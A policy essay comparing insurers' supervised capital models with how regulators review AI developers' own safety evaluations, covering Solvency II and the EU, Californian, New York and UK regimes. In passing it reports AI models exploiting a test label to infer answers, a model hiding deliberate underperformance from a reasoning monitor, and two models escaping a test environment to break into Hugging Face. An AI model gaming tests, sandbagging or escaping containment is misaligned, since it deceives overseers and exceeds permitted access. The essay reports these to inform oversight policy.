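# What the approval of insurers' internal risk models teaches about reviewing AI developers' own safety evaluations

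## Insurers' capital models and developers' safety evaluations

An insurer collects premiums before it pays claims, sometimes decades before. To protect claimants, the law requires it to hold capital, meaning assets beyond those set aside for expected claims. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, an insurer may calculate the required amount with a statistical model of its own possible losses, if its supervisor approves. The law calls this an "internal model", but this section uses the plainer name "capital model" to avoid confusion with AI models.

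AI developers seem to be in a similar position. They run many of the tests used to decide whether an AI model is dangerous and publish the results themselves, and governments must decide how much weight to give those results. Insurance supervisors have dealt with their version of this problem for years. Among other methods, they can require approval before an insurer uses its internal model, and they can withdraw that approval later. Whether such methods would work for AI evaluations depends on how alike the two situations are.

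### Why insurers hold capital, and how much

Solvency II, the EU's capital regime for insurers, took effect in January 2016, and the current UK rules are based on it. Its legal basis is *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009). According to the preamble, insurers should be able to absorb significant losses, and customers should have reasonable assurance that they will be paid on time. Customers can hardly check whether an insurer meets this standard when they buy a pension or a life policy.

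An insurer under these rules values its obligations at roughly what another insurer would charge to take them over. Whatever its assets are worth beyond that is, broadly, its "own funds". The solvency capital requirement, or SCR, is the amount of own funds it must have. The exact definition, in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, is the value at risk of the insurer's basic own funds at a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. (EIOPA is the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, which coordinates national supervisors.)

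Value at risk is a point on a ranking of possible losses. The ranking covers every way the insurer's next twelve months could go, from a quiet year to one with both a market crash and a flood, ordered by how much of its own funds each would destroy. The SCR is the loss that only one year in 200 exceeds. Formally, if L is the fall in own funds over the year, the SCR is the smallest amount x for which the probability that L is no greater than x reaches 99.5%. An insurer that simulates 100,000 possible years can estimate the SCR as roughly the 500th-largest loss.

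The requirement is called the "1-in-200 standard" because an insurer that holds exactly its SCR has a one-in-200 chance of using up its own funds within the year, if the calculation is right. The SCR doesn't reflect how large the loss would be in that case, so a loss just above the SCR counts the same as one five times as large.

The SCR has to cover insurance risk (life, non-life and health), market risk, credit risk and operational risk. For existing business, it covers unexpected losses, since the insurer has already provided for the expected ones. It also covers the business the insurer expects to write over the coming year. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises insurers, and its *General Provisions for the Calculation of the SCR* keep the same definition. Insurers must recalculate the SCR at least once a year. A separate minimum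 requirement is lower than the SCR, and an insurer that falls below this minimum and cannot quickly recover loses its licence.

### The standard formula and the capital model

Most of the difficulty is in estimating a loss that almost nobody has seen. Solvency II offers two routes. The default is the standard formula, a calculation that the regulator wrote for the whole market. It divides an insurer's risks into modules and puts a capital charge on each. For some risks the insurer applies a prescribed shock, such as a given rise in death rates, and measures how far its own funds would fall. For others it puts its figures into a set equation. It then combines the charges:

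SCR = √( Σ Corr(i,j) × SCR(i) × SCR(j) )

The sum runs over every pair of modules, and Corr(i,j) is the correlation the regulator has fixed for that pair. (An operational risk charge and an adjustment come afterwards.) In the directive's matrix, market risk has a correlation of 0.25 with each of the other modules. Non-life insurance risk has a correlation of 0.5 with counterparty default risk and zero with both life and health risk.

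An insurer can instead use a capital model. With a full model, it replaces the whole standard formula with its own forecast of the probability of different losses, and calculates the SCR from that forecast. With a partial model, it replaces some modules, or the figures for some business units, and keeps the standard formula for the rest. Under the PRA's *Solvency Capital Requirement* rules on internal models, an insurer needs permission to use either kind, and must justify the limited scope of a partial model. Few insurers use these models; 19 UK insurers had approval on the regime's first day, according to Actuarial Post's *PRA grants Solvency II internal model approvals*.

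A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose an insurer's market risk, taken alone, calls for capital of 100, and its underwriting risk (the risk that claims exceed what it charged for) calls for 80. If both were certain to go wrong together it would need 180. With the standard correlation of 0.25 it needs

√(100² + 80² + 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 80) = 142.8.

Suppose the insurer argues that its underwriting losses are unrelated to financial markets. With a correlation of zero, the last term disappears and the capital requirement falls to 128.1. That is 14.7 lower, a cut of about 10%, even though the insurer holds the same investments and policies.

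It is hard to tell whether a correlation of zero is wrong. With twenty years of annual results, the standard error on an estimated correlation near zero is about 0.23, so the data cannot distinguish 0 from 0.25. The insurer would need more than sixty years of stable history to do so with ordinary statistical confidence. Even then, it would have measured more or less the wrong thing, because the SCR depends on how the two risks behave in extreme years, and sixty years contain few or none.

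The regulator's 0.25 is no constant of nature either. In EIOPA's *The underlying assumptions in the standard formula for the Solvency Capital Requirement* (2014), the authority concedes that the choice of correlations has a "significant influence" on the result and that linear correlations are often unsuitable for the job. Insurance losses tend to be skewed, and risks that look unrelated in normal times can strike together in a crisis. EIOPA's answer was to treat the correlation as a correction factor. For two risks X and Y it looks for the value ρ that minimises

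| VaR(X+Y)² − VaR(X)² − VaR(Y)² − 2ρ × VaR(X) × VaR(Y) |

It chooses the number that brings the simple formula's result closest to the true combined loss. That number will suit some insurers better than others. An insurer with good evidence that its risks are less dependent on each other is therefore holding capital it does not need, but an insurer without such evidence has the same reason to claim weaker dependence. So the PRA lets an insurer count diversification only if it has identified what drives the dependence between its risks and has allowed for diversification failing in extreme scenarios.

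### Should firms build their own?

The strongest argument for internal models is that they can fit each insurer's own risks. *Use of internal models in ICS 2.0* (2017), from the CRO Forum, a group of large insurers' chief risk officers and so an interested party, gives an example. If n life policyholders each have a probability q of dying within the year, chance alone will make the observed death rate vary around q with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). With q at 1%, that is about 0.1 percentage points for 10,000 policies and 0.01 points for a million. A regulator who sets a single shock of 0.1 points for everyone therefore requires the smaller insurer to withstand one standard deviation of bad luck and the larger insurer to withstand ten.

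The example somewhat understates the risk to large insurers, because it treats q as known. If the insurer has misjudged q, for instance because a new disease is spreading, the error affects every policy at once and a larger portfolio gives no protection. But the general point still holds. Insurance Europe's *Internal models* (2018), which represents the views of the big reinsurers, gives an example from motor insurance, where claims relative to premiums have historically varied much more in the UK than in Germany, but the standard formula applies the same volatility figure to both. EIOPA agrees that the formula is not tailored to any particular firm and omits some risks, including inflation, except where other modules capture it indirectly.

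Insurers also argue that building a capital model makes them better at managing risk, because they use it to price policies, buy reinsurance and choose investments. The CRO Forum cites Equitable Life as a warning. Between 1956 and 1988, this British mutual sold savings policies that gave customers the option of a guaranteed annuity rate at retirement, but it never properly valued that guarantee. Market rates fell below the guaranteed rate in 1993, and policyholders chose the guarantee. This cost the company between £1bn and £1.5bn, and it closed to new business in December 2000. British regulators responded by requiring insurers to assess their own capital needs from the end of 2004.

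That is a good argument for making insurers model their risks, but a weaker one for letting the result set the legal capital requirement, because an insurer could use a model to manage its business while the regulator kept using the standard formula. The Forum's partial reply is that a common formula steers all insurers toward the risks for which it requires too little capital, leaving the whole industry exposed to the same shock.

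The case against begins with the 14.7 in the example. Every judgement that lowers the SCR frees money for dividends or growth, and a capital model contains many judgements. The CRO Forum acknowledges the worry that capital fell after banks began using their own models under Basel II, the equivalent banking regime, but said it knew of no evidence of the same thing under Solvency II, which was then eighteen months old. Insurance Europe adds that small changes to established capital models push requirements up as well as down. The PRA was more concerned. According to Actuarial Post's *PRA consultation paper on SolvencyII approved internal model*, it proposed to monitor the risk that capital would drift downward as approved models evolved.

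Complexity makes the incentive harder to police. A supervisor needs specialists who know the particular insurer's capital model, and the Forum concedes that such people can be hard to retain. Complexity also makes insurers harder to compare. When two insurers report different requirements, the difference may come from their risks, as intended, or from their methods, and the headline numbers do not show which. The industry replies that the standard formula makes insurers with different risks look comparable. That seems right, but the supervisor still has to separate differences in risk from differences in method.

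### How an AI developer's tests lead to a release decision

A developer-run evaluation is a test of an AI model that its developer carries out or commissions. Some evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computers. Others test the model's behaviour, such as whether it stays within its instructions, or its safeguards, such as whether a determined user can persuade it to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The leading developers each publish a safety framework, a policy that sets capability thresholds and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Developers report evaluation results in a system card, which is released with the model.

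OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) shows the whole process. The company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Its two thresholds are High and Critical.

In biology, High means that an AI model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. Nobody can responsibly test that directly. OpenAI reasons that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, so it sets four tests of that skill. The indicative threshold is about the 80th-percentile expert score on three of them and an expert consensus score on the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge.

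| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts each refusal as a correct answer, because OpenAI trains its AI models to decline some dangerous questions and a refusal could hide knowledge. This gives an upper bound on the score. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra misses the threshold on its raw score but clears it easily on the adjusted one. OpenAI took the cautious reading, found three of four tests above the threshold, and treated Astra as High. Like the correlation in the insurance example, the counting rule is a defensible assumption with a large effect, but here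 the firm chose the version less favorable to itself.

In biology, Critical means that a model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can carry out the full engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI used four prediction tasks as stand-ins, such as forecasting how mutations change the function of a human protein. Astra fell short on all of them, so the High safeguards stayed in place and the Critical ones did not apply. These thresholds are less well grounded. For three of the four, OpenAI says that setting one "is difficult" and that it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. On the protein task, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, so a modest change in the threshold would not alter the result. The gap was smaller on another task, predicting which variants of a virus shell will package properly. Astra scored 0.528 against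 0.600 there, so it matters more how well that threshold is justified.

The cybersecurity decision, by contrast, had no pass mark. An AI model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and execute new kinds of attack on such targets from a bare instruction. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that Astra had met some of those flaws in training, so it built a new set from recently disclosed ones. Astra also did well on that set, and used two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company's experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system, and Astra broke through both. OpenAI concluded from these results together that Astra met the definition of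 Critical. It judged Astra to be below High in AI self-improvement.

Because of the designation, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, encrypted copies of the system, and added monitoring that can halt a task when Astra appears to be exceeding its authority. It also initially restricted Astra's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI then judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the standard its framework sets for release, and launched Astra. Outside organisations contributed tests, including SecureBio on biology and Irregular on cybersecurity, but OpenAI set the thresholds, interpreted the results and decided to release the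 system.

### The argument from analogy

The idea of borrowing from finance is not new. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) recommended it, while noting that AI risk changes faster than most, often involves an adversary, covers an unusually broad range of harms, and falls largely on people outside the company. For insurance supervision in particular, the argument needs four premises:

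1. The firm knows more about its system than the reviewer does.
2. The firm gains from a favourable result.
3. Somebody can check the result against something other than the firm's word.
4. The reviewer can refuse to rely on the result, and something safe then applies.

A firm needs supervision because it knows more than its supervisor and has a stake in the answer. An outside check on that answer and a safe alternative to it give the supervisor a practical way to supervise the firm.

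The Astra card illustrates how a developer can know more about a test result than an outside reviewer. In an older biology test, the AI model had to pick the working proteins from groups of five without being told how many worked. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that some interim versions of the model had inferred that there was one per group from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true". A reviewer with only the scores would have missed this. MCNAIR was in roughly that position when it used public evidence to review Anthropic's judgement about Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had concluded "with some uncertainty" that this AI model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one.

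An insurer's financial gain from a favourable result is easy to measure. A developer gains an earlier release with fewer restrictions, which is harder to value but surely worth a great deal. Astra's developer announced an unfavourable result despite this incentive and accepted a delay because of it. But this is only one case, and the working exploits would have made the result awkward to deny, so cases where the evidence is less clear are more worrying.

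The comparison looks weakest when it comes to checking results. Insurers have losses every year that a supervisor can compare with the forecast, even if the 1-in-200 loss itself almost never appears. A developer's tests are proxies for harms that everyone hopes never to observe. OpenAI describes its scores as lower bounds, since better prompting or tools might draw out more capability. Unlike a hurricane, an AI model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for the previous AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra was told to do this, the result is evidence that it can hide deliberate errors, but not that it is inclined to.

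If the PRA refuses an insurer's capital model, the insurer must hold the amount of capital set by the standard formula. No regulator has written a standard formula for AI. The closest equivalent may be to treat an AI model as dangerous until the evidence shows otherwise. OpenAI did something close to this in August 2026, when its early tests of Astra meant it could not "rule out" the Critical level. It tightened safeguards and slowed the release before it had determined whether Astra reached that level. But OpenAI chose to do this, and whether a regulator could require it of an unwilling developer depends on the law.

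## Who can check AI developers' evaluations today

Governments' powers over an unwilling developer vary widely. As of early December 2026, the European Commission can demand a developer's evidence, run its own tests and, as a last resort, act to remove an AI model from the market. California can sue a developer that breaks its own published safety framework, but it can't order a test. Britain's expert testing institute has access only to the AI models developers agree to share. None of the three requires a developer to get official approval of its evaluations before releasing a model, whereas an insurer needs permission before using a capital model to set its SCR.

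### The European Union's duties for developers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It has rules for "general-purpose" AI models, which can do many tasks, and stricter rules for the most capable of these, which could cause harm across the EU. The Act calls this "systemic risk" and presumes that a model poses it if training the model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer whose model reaches this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks.

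Under Article 55, the developer of such an AI model must evaluate it with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the AI model secure. The Act does not list required tests or set pass marks, so thresholds like the ones OpenAI chose for Astra could satisfy it.

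Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk it would accept in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It releases a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, gets an unredacted copy of the developer's safety framework. It also gets a report on each model, with the evaluation results and the developer's reasons for releasing it.

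That report is due by the day of release. In some cases a developer can send an interim version then and the full one up to 15 working days later, so the AI Office may not see the whole argument until after the public has the AI model. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the AI model is much like one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

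OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A developer that does not sign still has its duties under Article 55 and must show in another way that it meets them.

### What the AI Office can do with the results

These duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't enforce them. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) had announced. A July amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed some of the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or August 2028, but did not delay enforcement of these duties. AI models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

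The AI Office can begin by using Article 91 to request the developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power "the foundation of the enforcement architecture", because the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information. A developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

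If the documents aren't enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists issues a formal alert about a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the AI model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint outside experts and to request access through an API (the interface through which other software sends the model questions) or by other technical means, including source code. With an API, testers can ask questions and score the answers, but they can't remove the model's training to refuse and see what it could answer without that training. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* described draft rules that list more kinds of access, including access to the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the infrastructure that hosts it.

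According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may then request that the developer comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It may request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

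The first of these powers doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate. If the Commission thought a developer's tests were too weak, it could fine the developer for breaching Article 55, but it has no equally clear power to request better tests. Before it could ask the developer to reduce the risk, it would have to run an evaluation and find serious cause for concern. So the Commission needs its own evidence to reject a developer's result, and can't simply reply that the developer hasn't shown enough.

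A developer that ignores a request from the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the rules apply wherever the company has its headquarters, and reports that the Commission can evaluate AI models before release. But the Act doesn't require a developer to wait for the Commission to finish before releasing a model.

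So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk AI models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). On September 11 a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall AI models "in extreme cases". It had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

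Those incidents also raised doubts about how much developers tell the Commission. In July, two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so his complaint may be more about a late notification than a missing one.

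Staffing could limit the AI Office more than the law does. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the office's powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That might be enough to investigate one or two AI models closely, but hardly enough to repeat every important test the leading developers run.

### California and New York

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new AI model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how much outside evaluators took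 part. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their own internal use of AI models, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to file a report, makes a false statement or doesn't follow its own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, one-fifteenth of the EU's maximum rate.

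No official can use SB 53 to order a new test or hold up a release. The law makes a developer's promises enforceable but does little to ensure that they are good enough. A developer that set a lax capability threshold, published it and stuck to it would probably have complied.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release an AI model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, giving the state grounds to stop a release. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The law will still be stricter than SB 53 in places. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million.

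The amended act also creates an oversight office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises the state's banks and insurers. The department's staff know how to question a company's own risk figures. But the act doesn't require the office to approve a developer's evaluations before a release.

Congress could override both laws, and two drafts from 2026 would do so. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A Senate draft goes further and would put a duty of care on AI companies and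 let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Neither draft has become law. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a measure on electricity costs as the only AI legislation Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

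### Britain's tests by agreement

The UK has no law on frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, is among the world's leading testers of AI models, but developers give it access voluntarily. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) notes that the institute "is not a regulator". The report adds that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that anything will happen when it and a company disagree about safety. If the institute found that a developer had badly underestimated a danger, the developer could release the model anyway.

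The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of a legal right to access AI models, of independent verification of safety claims and of any power to halt a release. It wants legislation, including a duty on developers to prevent harm. It also notes that most of the strongest AI models come from American and Chinese companies outside the UK's jurisdiction. The EU has the same problem and deals with it by making compliance with its rules a condition of selling there. Britain could try that too, but its market is smaller, so a developer would lose less by leaving.

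On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement on four "guardrails" for AI, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. It also offers companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, but this offer doesn't change the institute's legal position.

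The statement promises a bill on cybersecurity for essential services but doesn't mention one on AI. Burnham may prefer to work through the G20, whose presidency Britain takes on in 2027, or the omission may reflect disagreement within the government. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

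*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path. The institute has no legal powers, so it depends on developers' goodwill and could be reluctant to publish an unwelcome result. If it gained legal powers, it might get the access the law requires but lose some of the informal help that makes its tests good. The committee wants to add the powers and keep the voluntary cooperation, which seems sensible, though nobody yet knows whether the two would work well together.

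### Proposals for standing supervision

Insurance supervisors ask questions without waiting for an incident. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Wills proposes similar supervision for AI. A statute would ban certain activities, such as training an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would then receive regular reports on the developer's safety measures and test results. They could also request more information, read internal documents, interview staff at every level and sit in on meetings. At first they would mainly spread good practice from one developer to another. If serious risks appeared, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

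Regular access to a developer's staff would help a supervisor because many problems with evaluations don't show in a score. OpenAI's staff found the "single_true" label that gave away part of a biology test only because they read the transcripts. A supervisor who regularly spoke to the staff and saw their notes would have a fair chance of hearing about such a problem, while an official who received only the final report would depend on the developer to include it.

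*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind Wills's post, accepts supervision only where no other kind of regulation would achieve the goal, supervision could achieve it, and the goal matters enough to outweigh the danger of giving officials so much discretion. Wills thinks frontier AI meets these conditions, because fixed rules would go out of date too quickly and the worst risks are still too uncertain to write rules for.

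Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that the law should apply to large developers as companies, not to AI models that pass some technical threshold. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in 2024. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which got better answers by using more computing power on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading AI models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

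Even counting the operations is hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing power used to generate artificial training data, or a training run that failed and had to be restarted. Developers would have a reason to choose whichever answer kept them below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using a company's total yearly spending on AI research or computing power instead, and estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. Regulators could then also examine what no test of a finished AI model would reveal, such as whether an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems.

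This is a good argument about whom to supervise, but it leaves open what a supervisor should do with a particular evaluation, and the paper deliberately takes no position on the detailed requirements. A spending test can also miss a small company that cheaply adapts somebody else's powerful AI model. Under insurance law, the PRA both supervises the whole insurer and decides whether it may use a particular capital model.

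Wills acknowledges that under supervision, officials with wide discretion may act arbitrarily and companies may not know what they have to do to comply. Wills replies that discretion also allows a mild response to a mild problem, starting with informal advice, and that the statute should confine supervisors to the most serious risks. That restriction would limit what supervisors can act on, but it wouldn't ensure that they treat two developers with similar results consistently. Insurance supervisors have published standards for that purpose, but nothing as settled exists for AI evaluations.

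The worry about capture is that supervisors will defer too much to the companies they oversee, particularly when those companies could offer them much higher salaries. Wills answers that much depends on how the institution works and whom it hires. This is true, but it describes the problem more than it solves it.

Expertise is also hard to secure because governments often won't match industry pay. Wills suggests attracting people with public service and the chance to make important decisions. The UK institute's record suggests that this can work, at least for a research body. It's less clear that it would work for dozens of supervisors whose main job is reading other people's test reports, and insurers' chief risk officers have warned that specialists in capital models are hard to keep. Supervisors would also hold secrets worth stealing, so Wills proposes strong information security from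 the start.

### Four legal positions

The laws now in force, and New York's from January, give authorities these powers over an evaluation:

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 and, from 2027, RAISE | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the results | Yes | Mostly as published summaries | By agreement |
| Demand the evidence | Yes | Not routinely | No |
| Rerun the tests | Yes, on certain grounds | No | By agreement |
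| Reject the result | Indirectly, through fines or requests to reduce a risk | No, but the state can sue over false statements | No |
| Stop a release | Can request restriction, withdrawal or recall | No | No |

These differences come from four legal positions: disclosure, notification, outside testing and prior permission. One law can combine several of them. They are easiest to tell apart when a test result is unclear, as in August, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

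Under a disclosure rule, the developer must publish its assessment, including any doubts, and may then release the AI model. SB 53 works mainly this way, and so will the RAISE Act. Readers of the assessment may object, but the state can act only if the developer has said something false or broken its own framework.

Notification means the developer has to tell an authority, whether or not the public is told. The EU requires it for serious incidents and for AI models that cross the computing threshold, and developers that signed the code of practice also send their full evaluation reports. SB 53 requires it for incidents and for risks from internal use, and New York will require it for incidents. An official notified of the doubt about Astra could ask questions, but would need further power to act on the answers.

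Outside testing lets someone other than the developer try to resolve doubts about an evaluation. The UK tests by agreement with developers, as does the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 under an earlier name. Of these regimes, only the EU can require testing, and even there the developer can release the AI model during the testing.

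Under a prior permission rule, an AI model stays off the market until the developer has satisfied the authority. The EU, the UK, California and New York have no such rule for frontier AI models. China comes closer, since a company there must assess the safety of a public chatbot and register it before launch, although the assessment is mostly about forbidden content. The Senate draft would let the US government block an AI model, but would not necessarily require developers to ask first. Wills's proposal includes a licence, but it would be granted to the developer as a company, whereas an insurer's permission covers one particular capital model. An AI developer could therefore hold a licence for years without a supervisor formally accepting or rejecting any of its evaluations.

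## How a supervisor approves an insurer's model

An insurer must apply formally to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) for permission to use a capital model, and the PRA must answer in writing. The PRA's *Solvency II internal models* (2024) sets out the policy behind this process, which took effect on December 31, 2024, according to Insurance Business' *PRA publishes Solvency II statements of policy* (2024). The PRA's consultation draft, *Solvency II internal models* (2023), described the procedure step by step. After hearing from the industry, the PRA made a firmer promise about timing but kept the main stages, according to its *Review of Solvency II* (2024).

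### From first meeting to decision

The PRA wants an insurer to contact it well before applying. The two may agree on a pre-application review, depending on how complex the capital model is and how ready the insurer seems. Under the draft, the insurer should first put the model through a full cycle of validation, the regular review by people independent of those who built it, so that supervisors don't end up doing the insurer's checking for it. Supervisors give feedback at this stage, but the PRA warns that their feedback doesn't replace the insurer's own work.

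The insurer then submits a written application that its board has approved. The PRA first checks whether the application is complete. If something is missing, it tells the insurer what and may pause its work until the missing part arrives.

The PRA can ask for more information even when an application is complete. It gives reasons for the request, and waiting for the answers can delay the decision. If it is leaning towards refusal, it may tell the insurer what changes or conditions would make the capital model acceptable. The insurer can withdraw the application at any time before the decision, so formal refusals could be rare even if many applications fail.

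The PRA "intends" to decide within six months of receiving a complete application and promises "reasonable efforts" to do so. Six months was a statutory limit until Britain replaced the regulations it had inherited from EU membership. When four respondents to the consultation complained that the draft's wording was weaker than the old law, the PRA strengthened it a little but said it couldn't legally bind itself to a deadline. It also declined to estimate how long each stage would take, because that depends on the complexity and quality of the application. The pre-application review has no fixed length either, so the whole process can take much longer than six months.

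### What the insurer has to hand over

Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's draft, the file includes:

- an explanation of how the capital model covers all material risks that the insurer can quantify, and how the insurer uses it to manage them
- a technical description, with a justification of each assumption that could materially change the SCR
- the insurer's own assessment of the capital model's strengths, weaknesses and limitations, with a plan for improving it
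- the latest validation report, including its recommendations and what the insurer did about them
- an account of the skills, resources and objectivity of the people who build and validate the capital model
- the SCR under both the capital model and the standard formula, in as much detail as the insurer's risk categories allow
- the policy for changing the capital model later
- a justification of any outside models or data
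- confirmation that the application is complete and accurate, and that the insurer has not knowingly omitted any relevant fact

Supervisors can compare the two sets of SCR figures to quickly find the assumptions that matter. In the earlier example, an insurer needs 100 for market risk and 80 for underwriting risk. If both calculations give those figures but one total is 142.8 and the other is 128.1, the whole difference comes from how the insurer combines its risks, so the supervisor knows to ask about the correlation.

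The confirmation about omitted facts covers only those the insurer "knowingly" left out, so an insurer that never looked for a weakness can honestly sign it. The validation report partly makes up for this, because someone other than the model's builders has looked for weaknesses. AI developers would have the same problem. OpenAI's staff read their transcripts and found a label that gave away part of a biology test. A developer that hadn't read its transcripts could have missed the label and signed the same confirmation in good faith.

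The evidence in the file has to show that the insurer meets the requirements in the PRA's rules, of which these are the main ones:

- **Use test:** the insurer relies on the capital model widely in running the business.
- **Statistical quality:** the methods are sound, the assumptions realistic, and the data accurate, complete and appropriate.
- **Calibration:** the SCR comes directly from the capital model's forecast and meets the 1-in-200 standard.
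- **Validation:** independent reviewers regularly compare the results with experience and test how much they depend on key assumptions.
- **Documentation:** the insurer writes down how the capital model works and when it does not work effectively.
- **External models and data:** anything from a third party meets the same requirements as the insurer's own work.

### The insurer has to prove its case

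The rules put the burden of proof on the insurer. It must submit evidence that it meets every requirement, or identify the ones it fails and explain why. It must also be able to justify its assumptions. The PRA can refuse permission without proving the capital model wrong.

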